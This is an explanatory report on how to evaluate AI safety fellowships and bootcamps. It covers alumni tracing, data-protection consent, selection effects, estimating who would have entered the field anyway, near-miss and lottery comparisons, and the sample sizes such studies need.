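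A program can avoid most of this problem because it has a list of its participants. Clay could find only people who publicly mentioned the fellowship, while a program can search for every participant by name and knows whom it failed to find. BlueDot Impact, for example, asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile on its application form. For *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*, its staff went through the online presence of all 342 participants, including blogs and personal websites, and sent a survey in January 2024. They concluded that 123 people, or 36 percent (the post says 37), were working roughly full-time on AI safety.

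Even with a complete list, staff can misclassify people. They will usually count someone as outside the field if they find no sign of safety work, but some of these people may work at a ministry that doesn't name its employees. People also forget to update their profiles, so someone who left a think tank last spring may still appear to work there. A job title such as "research engineer" at a large AI company may or may not involve safety work. Tracers should therefore use three categories (in safety, not in safety, and unknown) and publish the size of each. Counting the unknowns as outside the field presents the worst case, in which none of them work in safety, as the actual result.

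In its *2026 MADS Employment Report* (2026), the University of Michigan School of Information reports that it knows the outcomes of 33 percent of 150 graduates of its online master's degree in data science, through its survey or other sources. An AI safety program that combined a survey with tracing could also publish the share of alumni whose outcomes it knows, which would be more useful to a funder than the survey's response rate alone.

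A program that uses both methods can also measure how often tracing goes wrong. Suppose 30 of a fellowship's 50 alumni answer the survey, and 15 of those 30 have safety jobs. Before reading the answers, someone traces all 50 alumni. Among the 30 respondents, the tracer correctly identifies 12 of the 15 people with safety jobs (80 percent) and wrongly places two of the other 15 in the field (about 13 percent).

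Among the 20 people who didn't answer, the tracer finds six apparent safety jobs. If x is the number of those 20 who actually have safety jobs, then 0.8x + 0.133 × (20 − x) should be about six, which gives x = 5. The estimate for the whole fellowship is 15 + 5 = 20 out of 50, or 40 percent, compared with 50 percent from the survey alone. This correction assumes tracing works equally well for people who answered and people who didn't. It may not, because someone who ignores surveys might also neglect their LinkedIn page. Still, the organizers would have an error rate to publish, and the cross-check takes only an afternoon for a cohort this size.

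### Consent and data protection

Public LinkedIn pages are still personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. A program based in the EU has to follow the GDPR for all its participants, wherever they live. The law can also cover programs elsewhere that monitor people in the EU. Britain has a very similar law, and the Philippines has its own Data Privacy Act. LinkedIn's user agreement also forbids members to copy profiles in bulk with software, so anyone tracing alumni within the rules may have to open the pages one by one.

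Organizers need a legal basis for keeping a record of what alumni do. The obvious one is consent, and a checkbox on the application form is an easy way to ask for it. Consent is valid under the GDPR only if people give it freely, though, and an applicant who must tick the box to get a place may not have a real choice. It's safer to make the box optional and tell applicants that it won't affect their chances. People can also withdraw consent later.

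The other likely legal basis is "legitimate interests". The organization writes down why it needs the information, whether it could manage with less, and whether its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned, who can object. Thomas-Walters recommended that a program either get fresh consent or document this kind of assessment before using old application data to study careers, because applicants provided that data to get a place.

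An organizer who collects information about alumni from LinkedIn also generally has to tell them, usually within a month. Research and statistics can be exempt when telling everyone would take disproportionate effort, but a program that has email addresses for its 40 alumni would have trouble claiming this exemption. The welcome pack can include a paragraph explaining that staff will look at public profiles after 6 and 24 months, what they will record, and how to opt out.

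Replacing names with codes reduces the harm if a spreadsheet leaks, but the data is still personal as long as somebody holds the key. Published results can also identify people in small cohorts. If a program with 13 fellows reports that 12 are in AI safety and one has moved to an AI company's product team, everyone who was there knows who that is. Clay dealt with this by keeping the raw data private and deciding on each access request individually. People from outside the major AI safety organizations had to explain why they wanted it.

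Kairos, which runs AI safety talent programs, is building a shared database called Talent Commons. It describes the project as a "consent-first" way to share information about program participants and job applicants. If several programs used it, a person who had attended three of them might need to report a new job only once. Programs would also find it easier to keep in touch with people whose email addresses had changed. But more organizations would be able to see each record, so people should know who has access before they agree. They should also be able to share their job title with a researcher without sharing an old rejection with an employer.

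A database that alumni must agree to join can miss the same people as a survey. Alumni who want a job in AI safety or already have one are the most likely to join, while those who have moved on to other work have little to gain. If 60 of a program's 100 alumni join and 45 of them have safety jobs, the true share for all alumni could be anywhere from 45 to 85 percent, because the program doesn't know what the other 40 are doing. The program should count anyone who later withdraws as unknown and keep them in the denominator.

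## Estimating who would have entered the field anyway

Even when organizers know where all their alumni work, they can't observe the program's baseline entry rate (p0 in the formula for people added), because nobody can see what those alumni would have done without the program. Organizers can still estimate the rate from their own records by asking alumni, comparing what people were doing before and after the program, or reviewing careers one at a time. Each method is more trustworthy than the one before it, and the estimates tend to be far below the published placement figure.

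### Who applies and who gets in

The main reason to expect a high p0 is the selection effect, the part of an outcome that comes from who got in rather than what the program did. Suppose a bootcamp has 100 applicants. Twenty-five are very committed to AI safety and have a 60 percent chance of entering the field within two years without the camp. The other 75 have a 10 percent chance. The camp has 20 places, and its interviewers are good at spotting commitment, so 16 places go to people from the committed group. Even if the camp had no effect, about 10 of the 20 would enter the field (16 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.1), and the organizers could report a placement rate of 50 percent. The expected rate for the whole applicant pool is only 22.5 percent.

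Applicants have also selected themselves before any interview. In a comment on Holton and Yagudin's assessment of AI Safety Camp, one of the camp's organizers pointed out that participants must already have heard of AI safety to find the camp. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* quotes a similar remark by Jamie Bernardi, who helped run BlueDot's courses: people take a course because the topic already interests them, so you never know which of their later steps the course caused. This self-selection can be strong even when a program accepts most applicants. A camp alumnus recalled that about 80 percent of applicants were accepted in 2018, when almost everyone who applied was serious.

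MATS has data on selection during admissions. Its *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* tests whether a score for how well applicants' motivation fit the program's aims predicted which of 2,199 applicants mentors later ranked as candidates. Applicants in the top fifth on this score were about four times as likely to be ranked as those in the bottom fifth. But the score was far from decisive. A randomly chosen ranked applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The number and length of applicants' previous safety activities predicted almost nothing. So MATS seems to favor motivated people more than people with a long list of courses. The effect could well be stronger at ML4Good, where interviewers put motivation first.

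As a program gets better at choosing motivated people, its placement figure can rise while the number of people it adds to the field falls. Thomas-Walters made this point about the very best applicants, who may go on to do the most important work but are also the most likely to have found a safety job without the program. A reader of the audit replied that picking out such people saves employers some of the work of screening. That would be useful, but it wouldn't add anyone to the field.

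### Asking alumni

The cheapest way to estimate p0 is to ask alumni what they would have done without the program. In its 2024 survey, MATS asked a question like this about publications, and 78 percent said that theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the fellowship. (The identical share working on alignment is a coincidence.)

Combining "possibly" and "probably" hides most of the information. Suppose "possibly" means a 25 percent chance that the publication depended on MATS, and "probably" means 75 percent. MATS would then be responsible for about 20 percent of the publications if everyone in the 78 percent had chosen "possibly", and about 59 percent if they had all chosen "probably".

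Crediting MATS with a publication is also different from crediting it with a career. The most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where safety researchers discuss their work. Someone who would have become a safety researcher anyway could truthfully say that a particular post would not exist without MATS. Respondents reported a more modest effect on timing, with 10 percent saying MATS had sped up their publication by more than six months and 14 percent saying by one to six months.

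In the same survey, 30 percent of alumni said they would have attended without the stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. Thomas-Walters considers this possibly the most significant finding, because people who would do a research fellowship unpaid are the ones most likely to have entered alignment research anyway. On this reading, MATS may be "measuring its selection function and reporting it as its treatment effect".

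That is plausible, but the 30 percent isn't an estimate of p0. Some people may have been willing to go unpaid because they saw no other way into the field. Others may have had savings, since Kidd has written that many MATS scholars came from highly paid industry jobs or could have had such jobs. The 70 percent who wanted a stipend may also include people with good alternatives in AI safety.

People can also sincerely value a program that did little for them. An article on NextBillion, a site about business and development, describes an advice service that had more "promoters" than "detractors" among the farmers who used it. An evaluation that included a randomized trial showed that the service had failed in its main purpose, which was to increase their knowledge of good farming practices. Alumni of a fellowship face a harder question than the farmers did, because they have to imagine what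 they would have done over several years without the program.

A few alumni think a program set them back. One MATS respondent called the experience slightly negative overall and said it had slowed their involvement in AI safety. Organizers who ask only how much a program helped will miss these alumni, who should be subtracted from the number of people the program added to the field.

Alumni can probably give better answers about how a program helped than about whether they needed it. In the later survey behind *Where do MATS alumni go?*, 32 respondents credited MATS with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger resume, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. These answers are useful to anyone redesigning the fellowship, but they don't help estimate p0.

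#### Future Academy's formula

Impact Academy, an education nonprofit, turned self-reports into a score. Its Future Academy was a free six-month program in 2022 and 2023 for students and young professionals. It wasn't specifically about AI safety, but AI was among the problems it hoped fellows would work on. For Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective*, staff rated each fellow's expected career contribution before and after the program. The ratings they gave were 0, 1, 2 and 10. A 10 went to someone who had taken significant action, such as getting a junior job in a priority field, and who made a convincing case that they could excel there. Staff then multiplied the gain by the program's share of influence, which could be 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1:

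**credit = (rating after − rating before) × influence**

In the evaluation's example, an imaginary fellow, Alice, goes from 2 to 10. Alice and the staff estimate that 10 percent of the change was due to the program, so the credit is (10 − 2) × 0.1 = 0.8. If they had chosen the next option, 0.5, the credit would have been 4, five times as much for the same career.

The ratings for the whole program added up to 28 before and 79 after. Impact Academy took credit for 22.8 of the 51 points gained, or about 45 percent, and about four fellows accounted for most of that. If each of those four went from 1 to 10 and staff set the influence at 0.5, together they would contribute 18 points. With an influence of 0.1, they would contribute 3.6, and the program's total would fall from 22.8 to 8.4. The cost per point would rise from about $10,000 to about $27,000.

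Subtracting the starting rating is a clear improvement on counting successful alumni, and Impact Academy warned readers that it might be too enthusiastic about its own impact. But the result depends heavily on the influence numbers, which are the fellows' and staff's own guesses. It also isn't clear what these numbers mean. An influence of 50 percent could mean that there was an even chance the change would not have happened without the program, which is what an estimate of p0 needs, or that the program deserves half the credit for a change that would have happened anyway.

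A program that has to rely on a survey can avoid this ambiguity by asking for a probability: "How likely is it, from 0 to 100 percent, that you would be working in AI safety today if we had turned you down?" It can also ask applicants what they will do if they don't get in. They may exaggerate their determination, but their answers can't be influenced by knowing how things turned out.

### Comparing before and after

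To analyze its 2022 alignment course, BlueDot Impact used participants' application forms and CVs rather than relying on alumni's memories. Staff judged that 18 of the 342 participants, or 5 percent, were already working on AI safety when they were accepted. By early 2024 the number was 123, or 36 percent. Subtracting the original 18 leaves at most 105 people, or 31 percent, whom the course could have brought into the field.

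BlueDot then checked what those 105 had written about their plans. Eighty-five had already wanted to work in AI safety and had some idea of how to do it. The other 20 had either planned a different career or had no career plan. These 20 make up about 6 percent of the course, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be working in AI safety if they hadn't taken it.

The course cost roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total, so each way of counting also gives a cost per person.

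| Who counts | People | Share of 342 | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone working in AI safety in 2024 | 123 | 36% | about £1,200 |
| Those not working in it at the start | 105 | 31% | about £1,400 |
| Those who had also shown no interest in a safety career | 20 | 6% | about £7,500 |

Even £7,500 is a low cost for bringing a new person into the field, though it excludes anything other programs later spent on training them.

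The course could have added more or fewer than 20 people to the field. Some of the 20 might have entered it anyway, because they were already interested enough in AI alignment to apply for a course on it, and ChatGPT came out later that year and made many more people think about AI risk. BlueDot credits the course with all 20 in its conclusion, but with only "most" of them in the analysis above it.

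But many people who want a safety career never get one, so some of the 85 may have needed the course. If a quarter of the 85 would have failed without it, and we count all 20 of the others, the course added about 41 people, or 12 percent. If half would have failed, it added about 62, or 18 percent. BlueDot claims only that the course helped the 85 find good roles sooner and do better in them.

BlueDot also had no reliable record in 2022 of who came to each session or did the reading, and the 342 are the people it offered places to. Someone who skipped every session and joined a safety organization a year later would be among the 105.

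More generally, a before-and-after comparison counts everything else that changed in the meantime as an effect of the program. Over those two years, participants finished degrees and took other courses. There were also more jobs to apply for, including at Apollo Research and what is now the UK's AI Security Institute, which both started in 2023. Applicants whom BlueDot rejected experienced the same two years, so they would make a better comparison than the participants' own past.

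### Reviewing careers one at a time

AI Safety Camp is the only one of the 17 programs in Thomas-Walters's audit that has commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The organizers paid Arb Research $10,000 for it. Holton and Yagudin surveyed participants from all the camps, and about a tenth replied. Arb also traced 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, whether or not they had answered the survey. All three camps took place online, long enough ago for participants to have had time to publish since.

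From these two sources, the assessment arrives at very different rates depending on the question.

| Question | People | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Survey: do you work on AI safety or have a side project in it? | 17 of 24 | 70.8% |
| Tracing: did they first publish on AI or AI safety after the camp? | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| Survey: was the camp pivotal in getting you to start alignment research? | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
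| Tracing: did they first publish after the camp, with no earlier research experience in AI or a related field? | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Survey: was the camp pivotal, if everyone who didn't answer would have said no? | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

A fundraiser could have used the 70.8 percent without saying anything false. But it includes people who were in the field before the camp, and people with only a side project. Eight of the 24 respondents said that they were already heading toward safety research and that the camp had given them a nudge. Only four called it pivotal. (Elsewhere the assessment mentions five, which would raise the rate to 20.8 percent and the worst case to 2 percent.)

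The tracing avoided the survey's low response rate. Arb looked for people who had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterward. It excluded papers from the camp project and its follow-ups, so that people didn't count just for finishing what they had started at the camp. Twenty-one people qualified. Arb then removed 13 who already had research experience in AI or a related field, since they might well have published without the camp. The remaining eight had plausibly changed direction after attending.

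Both filters can remove people whom the camp brought into the field. A machine learning student who switched to safety because of the camp would fail the test of earlier research experience. Ignoring follow-up papers may be a bigger problem. In a comment on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, an alumnus wrote that their camp project was basically still going on at Apollo Research, and that without the camp there was a good chance they would never have become a safety researcher. If all of that person's papers grew out of the project, Arb's method would leave out one of the camp's best results.

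The eight who passed may also include people who would have entered the field without the camp. They had all applied to a research program on AI safety, and Holton and Yagudin acknowledge that people who seem to change course after a camp might have done so anyway.

Publication counts are a rough measure of whether someone has entered the field, and Arb called them flawed, but anyone can check them. People who work in policy or operations may never publish research, and neither may researchers whose employers keep their results private. Someone who wrote one paper and then left the field would still count, as would someone whose only paper was about AI in general. Arb didn't judge the papers' quality, because it is often unclear how much a paper helps safety and how much it just makes AI more capable.

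Holton and Yagudin gave the most weight to the 7.9 percent figure and estimated a range of 5 to 10 percent around it, with 70 percent confidence, assuming the camp kept running in the same way. The figure is based on only eight people, so even if Arb classified everyone correctly, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 15 percent. Still, Holton had expected virtually every participant to be on the way to safety research already, and was surprised to find several clear exceptions.

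The uncertainty greatly affects the estimated cost per added researcher. The organizers had proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and Arb assumed about 100 participants. Each added researcher would then cost from $6,000 (the small budget and a 10 percent rate) to $60,000 (the large budget and a 5 percent rate). The assessment's summary gives a narrower range of $12,000 to $30,000.

#### Arb's ties to the camp

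Arb's directors attended the camp, and the assessment presents Gavin Leech, a co-founder of Arb, as a typical researcher produced by it. Leech was also one of the few survey respondents who called the camp pivotal. Without Leech's answer, the share who did so would be 3 of 23, or 13 percent.

This is less worrying for the main conclusion, which comes from the tracing. Holton investigated independently, although Arb's directors and the camp's organizers could comment before publication. The step most open to bias is deciding which of the 21 people had enough earlier experience to be left out. Someone with no ties to the camp could repeat that step from public profiles in a day or two.

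#### Later outcomes

AI Safety Camp has since published more outcomes but no newer estimate of how many people it brought into the field. In its 2025 appeal, the camp reported that projects started there had received $1.4 million in grants, up from roughly $600,000 in Arb's assessment. A fundraising page on Manifund, a site where donors fund such projects, lists 43 jobs in AI safety and 10 new organizations. These figures are not adjusted for people who would have found such jobs anyway.

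The 2025 appeal also quotes Ariel Gil, whose AI Standards Lab began as a camp project. Gil guessed that without the camp, full-time work in the field would have come at least a year later, so the camp may have sped up Gil's entry rather than brought in someone who would not otherwise have joined.

The camp had run 11 editions by the time of its 2026 fundraiser, so the 5 to 10 percent comes from editions that are now fairly old. The camp has also grown, from 32 team members in the fourth edition to 130 in the ninth. A larger camp may reach more people who are new to the field, which would lower p0, but fewer of them may become researchers.

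BlueDot's strictest count and Arb's both come to about one in six of the alumni who had succeeded in some broader sense. At BlueDot, 20 of the 123 people in safety work had shown no interest in such a career beforehand. At AI Safety Camp, 48 of the 101 traced participants had published on AI or AI safety, and eight of those 48 had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. The criteria are so different that the similarity is probably a coincidence, and one in six shouldn't become a rule of thumb. But a funder who sees a placement figure with no allowance for p0 should expect the number of people added to the field to be much smaller.

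### Is p0 lower outside the hubs?

Organizers outside the hubs have a good argument that their participants are less likely to have entered the field anyway, because they have fewer other ways in. In the comments on Arb's assessment, Kidd wrote that without MATS, junior researchers would apply for funding, move to a hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails. One of AI Safety Camp's organizers agreed that this was true of MATS participants but said it was very much not true of the camp's. Many of them have jobs and try out safety research part-time, and they may not be able to move across the world on the chance of finding a mentor.

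The best evidence for a low p0 comes from Impact Academy, which looked for newcomers. Forty percent of Future Academy's fellows came from Southern and Eastern Europe. Many people first hear about AI safety through the effective altruism movement, but 88 percent of the fellows had spent less than 100 hours on effective altruism and had never been to one of its meetups. Staff rejected dozens of applicants for being too involved already. They also surveyed some of the other people they had turned down, and 10 of the 14 who replied had done nothing similar. So programs can find capable people outside the hubs who have no obvious alternative.

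It also fits that Impact Academy credited itself with 45 percent of its fellows' progress, while only 20 of BlueDot's 105 new entrants (19 percent) had no earlier interest. But the two percentages measure different things, and Impact Academy's staff helped choose the numbers used to calculate the 45 percent.

Future Academy's fellows, though, were new to these ideas mainly because of its admissions policy. A bootcamp in Warsaw that admits the most committed applicants could have as high a p0 as one in London. ML4Good (2026) recruits regionally but looks for people who have taken a first step into AI safety, even if only by reading extensively about it. *Experience report ML4Good AI governance bootcamp Lyon May* is by an Indian project manager living in Germany who had learned about AI governance careers from a book by 80,000 Hours and found the bootcamp on that organization's job board. People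 like this live outside the hubs but have already found the field online and started looking for a way in. This participant wasn't yet sure that the arguments about AI risk held up, however, so the camp may still have made a difference.

A lower p0 also wouldn't guarantee that a program adds more people. Where there are few employers, it is hard to find a job in the field even after a program. Suppose a fellowship in London raises its participants' chance of working in AI safety from 50 to 70 percent, and one in Manila raises it from 10 to 25 percent. The London program adds 20 people per 100 participants and the Manila program adds 15, despite Manila's much lower p0.

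An online program could use its existing records to test whether p0 is lower outside the hubs, because people in hubs and elsewhere take the same course. BlueDot could look up where its 105 new entrants lived when they applied in 2022. If the 20 who had shown no interest in a safety career came mostly from outside the hubs, and the 85 who already had plans came mostly from London and the Bay Area, that would be a good reason to think it is.

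## Comparing alumni with applicants who were turned down

Rejected applicants can provide better evidence about p0 than alumni can. They wanted the same training at the same time and saw the same new jobs open up, and the program still has their names and application scores. If 50 percent of a program's alumni work in AI safety after 18 months, compared with 35 percent of very similar applicants it rejected, the program probably accounts for about 15 of those 50 percentage points. No program in Thomas-Walters's 2026 audit had published such a comparison, so Thomas-Walters proposed a study that organizers could run with their existing records.

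### The proposed study

Organizers first decide what counts as success. Thomas-Walters suggested full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a secondary measure. Counting from the decision gives both groups the same 18 months, including the five that alumni spent in the program.

The organizers use the scores from a past admissions round to list the people they admitted and the near-miss applicants, who were rejected with scores just below the cutoff. Someone then looks up both groups on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings and compares the share of each that works in AI safety. This requires no survey and no changes to the program's next cohort.

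The hardest part is looking up both groups in the same way. Staff hear about alumni's new jobs in group chats and at reunions, but they rarely hear from people they rejected. If they include this information in the comparison, they will find more of the alumni's jobs and the program will look better than it was. One reader of the audit recommended that whoever classifies the jobs shouldn't know who attended. Many alumni list the program on their profiles, so someone else would have to copy out only the employers, job titles and dates for the classifier.

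The same reader wanted organizers to post their definitions and planned analysis publicly before anyone sees the data. Another reader explained that otherwise a program could run the whole study privately and share the results only if they were good.

### What each comparison estimates

Suppose several bootcamps score applicants from 0 to 100 and admit everyone who scores at least 70. Eighteen months later, the organizers find these (invented) results, with equal numbers of people in each score band.

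| Score | Decision | Working in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 60–64 | Rejected | 26% |
| 65–69 | Rejected | 30% |
| 70–74 | Admitted | 46% |
| 75–79 | Admitted | 50% |

The share is 48 percent among everyone admitted and 28 percent among everyone rejected, a difference of 20 points. In a near-miss comparison, which uses only the two score bands next to the cutoff, the difference shrinks to 16 points. Some of that is still a selection effect. The share rises by four points from one band to the next even where the decision is the same, so people with higher scores would have done a little better anyway.

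A regression discontinuity accounts for this slope. The analyst fits one line to the results below the cutoff and another to the results above it, then measures the gap between the lines at 70. In this example, the lower line reaches 32 percent at the cutoff and the upper line starts at 44 percent, so the estimated effect is 12 percentage points.

In practice some people above the cutoff decline their place, and the organizers give it to someone below. The gap then has to be scaled up:

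**effect = jump in the share working in AI safety ÷ jump in the share attending**

If crossing the cutoff raises the chance of attending from 10 to 90 percent, the effect of attending is the 12-point difference at the cutoff divided by 0.8, or 15 points. This method is called a fuzzy regression discontinuity. It estimates the effect on people whose attendance depended on which side of the cutoff they were on, so it isn't very informative about someone who scored 95.

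An admission lottery doesn't depend on the scores being comparable. A program might pick 60 applicants it would be happy to teach and admit 30 of them at random. Only chance separates the two groups, so the difference in their later careers estimates the program's average effect on all 60, including the strongest. Some research funders hold a draw only among borderline applicants. RoRI, an institute that studies how research works, calls this partial randomization in *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*. A program that did this would again learn only about borderline applicants, but it wouldn't have to guess how much of the difference came from their scores.

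A cutoff is useful for a study only if nobody has adjusted scores to get favorites over it. At a small bootcamp with a cutoff of 70, the interviewer who likes an applicant may also decide whether to score them 69 or 71. If that happens often, the people just above the cutoff will be those who made the best impression, and they won't be comparable with the people just below. Organizers can check for this by counting applicants on each side. An unusual number of 70s and 71s and very few 68s and 69s would suggest that scores were adjusted. For future rounds, organizers can lock the scores before they choose the cutoff.

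### Evidence from other fields

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared recent PhDs who narrowly won a Dutch early-career grant of €250,000 with those who narrowly lost. The funder gave grants only to applicants who scored above a cutoff. Later, 26 percent of the narrow winners and 10 percent of the narrow losers won a mid-career grant. Ten to 16 years after the competition, 28 percent of the narrow winners and 19 percent of the narrow losers were full professors. Applicants in neighboring ranks elsewhere on the list had similar chances of a mid-career grant, so winning the early-career grant, rather than ability, probably caused the jump at the cutoff.

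But some of the gap arose because the losers were less likely to apply for a mid-career grant. Only 40 percent of them did, compared with 59 percent of the narrow winners. Bol and colleagues found that this wasn't because the losers had left academia or moved abroad. If the losers had applied as often as the winners, and succeeded as often as the losers who did apply, about 15 percent of them would have won a grant instead of 10 percent.

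Near-miss applicants to a fellowship may get discouraged too. The fellowship's measured effect would then include harm done by its own rejection letters, which nobody would have received if the fellowship didn't exist. Fellowships could reduce this problem with little effort by telling applicants how close they came, as Bol and colleagues recommend to research funders.

RoRI later analyzed more than 100,000 applications to 14 funding programs. Among all applicants, 26 percent of those who won early-career funding went on to win later-career funding, compared with 15 percent of those who didn't. Among applicants near the cutoff, the figures were 20 and 18 percent, though RoRI had to estimate the cutoff because most of the funders had no hard one. Most of the 11-point gap therefore came from preexisting differences between winners and losers. A fellowship that compared its alumni with everyone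 it had rejected could overstate its effect just as badly.

#### A training program in Chile

The best precedent for a training program comes from a study of Start-Up Chile, a government-funded program in Santiago, far from the main technology hubs. The program gave new companies about $40,000 and six months of shared office space. *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) draws on records of 3,258 applicants, 616 of whom took part. Two months in, participants could compete for a place in a smaller school that offered monthly progress meetings, advice from industry experts and introductions to useful contacts.

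For companies near the cutoff, Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee found no evidence that the money and office space helped by themselves. Adding the school roughly tripled the money that companies went on to raise, from $37,000 to $112,000 on average, and doubled their number of employees from 0.9 to 1.8. Leatherbee sat on Start-Up Chile's advisory board at the time, but the study does not make the basic program look effective. AI safety programs that offer both a stipend and mentoring could use the same approach to find out which matters more.

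The school had no official cutoff, but the researchers noticed that its staff usually rejected companies that scored below 3.6 in a pitch competition. Of companies that scored between 3.1 and 3.5, 8 percent got in, compared with 54 percent of those between 3.6 and 4.0. The researchers also found that companies on either side of 3.6 had mostly been similar beforehand, although those above it were more likely to have already raised money from friends and family.

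Only 9 percent of applicants answered a survey, while 72 percent of participants answered a later one. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee therefore also searched the web for every applicant, accepted or rejected. They found investment from specialist investors for fewer than 3 percent of applicants, whereas 66 percent of the applicants who answered the survey had raised outside money. The survey counted more kinds of funding, but successful founders were probably also more willing to reply. An AI safety program that surveyed its rejected applicants could easily get more replies from the successful ones too.

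#### A conference and two careers services

Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) studied EAGxAustralia, an effective altruism conference they had helped organize. They had no cutoff to use, so they surveyed attendees before the conference and six months after it, and asked the same questions of people who hadn't attended, mostly from a mailing list. They subtracted the change among non-attendees from the change among attendees, a method called difference-in-differences. About 42 percent of people dropped out between the two surveys, leaving 78.

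Nineteen of the 20 numerical measures showed no significant difference. The exception was donations, where attendees gave $43 more than before and non-attendees gave $1,263 less. Fodor and Tidmarsh think this result is spurious. They asked about donations over the past six months, but some people donate once a year, near the end of Australia's tax year in June. Those people appeared to have stopped giving because the second survey went out in March.

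The two groups also differed from the start. Attendees knew 13 people in the community well enough to ask a favor, compared with five for non-attendees, and they were probably younger. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes differences that stay the same over time, but not the effect of one group's lives changing faster. That would be a serious problem in a study of careers. If most of a bootcamp's alumni are students about to graduate and most of the comparison group already have settled jobs, more of the alumni will start new jobs whatever the bootcamp did.

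Animal Advocacy Careers, a nonprofit that helps people find work helping animals, avoided this by choosing applicants at random in two trials of careers advice. It invited 68 of 134 applicants to a one-hour call and 161 of 321 applicants to a nine-week online course, and told the rest that it couldn't offer them the service. Six months later, people invited to a call reported more career steps than those it had refused. For example, about one in ten more had found a new role that they thought would let them do more for animals. People invited to the course reported more changes to their career plans.

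But many people never completed the second survey, and dropout was higher in the groups that got no advice. Random assignment makes groups similar at the start, but they may stop being comparable if different kinds of people stop answering. When the research organization Rethink Priorities reanalyzed the data, it found effects of similar size, none of them statistically significant. A reader who had discussed the study with its authors wasn't confident that either service had worked.

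The nonprofit also compared people's jobs on LinkedIn between 7.5 and 13 months after they applied. It found the results promising. They don't depend on who answered a survey, but a year is a short time to change careers. Admitting applicants by lottery and later tracing their profiles would probably be the most convincing study an AI safety program could run.

### How many people a study needs

Two groups of 20 people will often differ by chance alone. The usual aim is 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference if it really exists, with no more than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is approximately:

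**people per group = 7.85 × [p1 × (1 − p1) + p0 × (1 − p0)] ÷ (p1 − p0)²**

Here p1 is the share of admitted applicants who enter the field, and p0 is the share of the comparison group who do. To detect a difference between shares of 60 percent and 40 percent, a study needs 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.24) ÷ 0.04, or about 95 people in each group.

| Admitted applicants in the field | Comparison group in the field | People needed per group |
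|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 95 |
| 25% | 10% | 97 |
| 50% | 40% | 385 |
| 45% | 40% | 1,531 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many people. These figures are for a lottery or a simple comparison of two groups. A regression discontinuity often needs about three times as many people, because the analyst has to estimate the slope of each line as well as the gap between them.

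A single bootcamp is much too small for this comparison. Suppose a camp raises its participants' chances of working in the field from 40 to 60 percent. If the organizers compare 20 participants with 20 near-misses, they have only about a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Even if the results match these rates exactly, with 12 of 20 participants and 8 of 20 near-misses in the field, the 95 percent confidence interval for the camp's effect runs from a loss of 10 percentage points to a gain of 50.

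It would be wrong to conclude from such a study that the camp doesn't work. Several readers raised this worry about Thomas-Walters's proposal, and it also applies to the conference in Australia. One reader calculated that a survey of 78 people had a 23 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 points on the answer scales, and that it would have needed about 200 people in each group. Small programs should publish the interval rather than reduce it to a verdict of "effect" or "no effect".

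Bootcamps with 15 to 20 places therefore have to pool their results. With about 40 interviewees for the 20 places at each camp, five ML4Good camps would provide roughly 100 participants and 100 people who reached the interview but didn't get in. If 60 percent of the participants and 40 percent of the others entered the field, the interval would narrow to between 6 and 34 points. Looking up all 200 people would take about 33 hours at ten minutes each. But ML4Good would need about 20 camps, or data shared by other organizations, to detect a difference of 10 points.

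Organizers who pool data should compare each camp's participants with the same camp's near-misses and then average the differences. Otherwise a camp in a city with many safety jobs could distort the result by contributing most of the participants but few of the near-misses. The organizers also have to agree on what counts as a safety job. The average could still hide that one camp is excellent and another is useless.

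### Objections to using rejected applicants

Admissions scores predict later performance poorly. MATS found that application information explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of its fellows. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who assessed 60 junior researchers and had first rated the two who did best "somewhat above average" and "below average". This noise helps a near-miss study, because if a score of 71 is barely better evidence of talent than a score of 69, the people on each side of the cutoff are alike.

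Inconsistent scoring is more of a problem. A reader with experience of technical hiring described a failed round in which the interviewers had different ideas of a strong candidate, but the final scores didn't show this. If one interviewer is strict and another generous, an applicant given 68 by the first may be stronger than one given 72 by the second. Programs can check for this by looking at applications that two people scored. If the two scores differ a lot, it's better to compare applicants who had the same interviewer.

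MATS doesn't have a single cutoff. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports that about 600 of the program's 2,200 applicants in 2026 reached the final stage, where each mentor ranked the people who had applied to work with them. About 120 got offers and others went on waitlists. A regression discontinuity at the line between the top 600 and everyone else would be useless, because people just above it had almost no chance of an offer. MATS could instead compare the last people each mentor accepted with the first people on that mentor's waitlist.

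#### The best participants

A more serious objection is that the people near the cutoff aren't the ones who matter most. The person who had worked with ML4Good thinks its camps are run mainly for their best three participants, and pointed out that a near-miss study would never compare those three with anyone. This person had also never seen someone admitted with one of the lowest ratings end up among the best. Thomas-Walters replied that a program's effect may be largest near the cutoff, because the strongest applicants need it least.

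Neither of them has data on this. A top applicant might have found a safety job anyway but become a much better researcher because of a mentor they met at the camp, and a study of who got jobs would miss that. Thomas-Walters accepts that a regression discontinuity is better for deciding whether to admit 70 people instead of 60 than for deciding whether a program should exist. The question of how many to admit still matters, since programs often ask funders for money to expand.

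#### Mentors and short timelines

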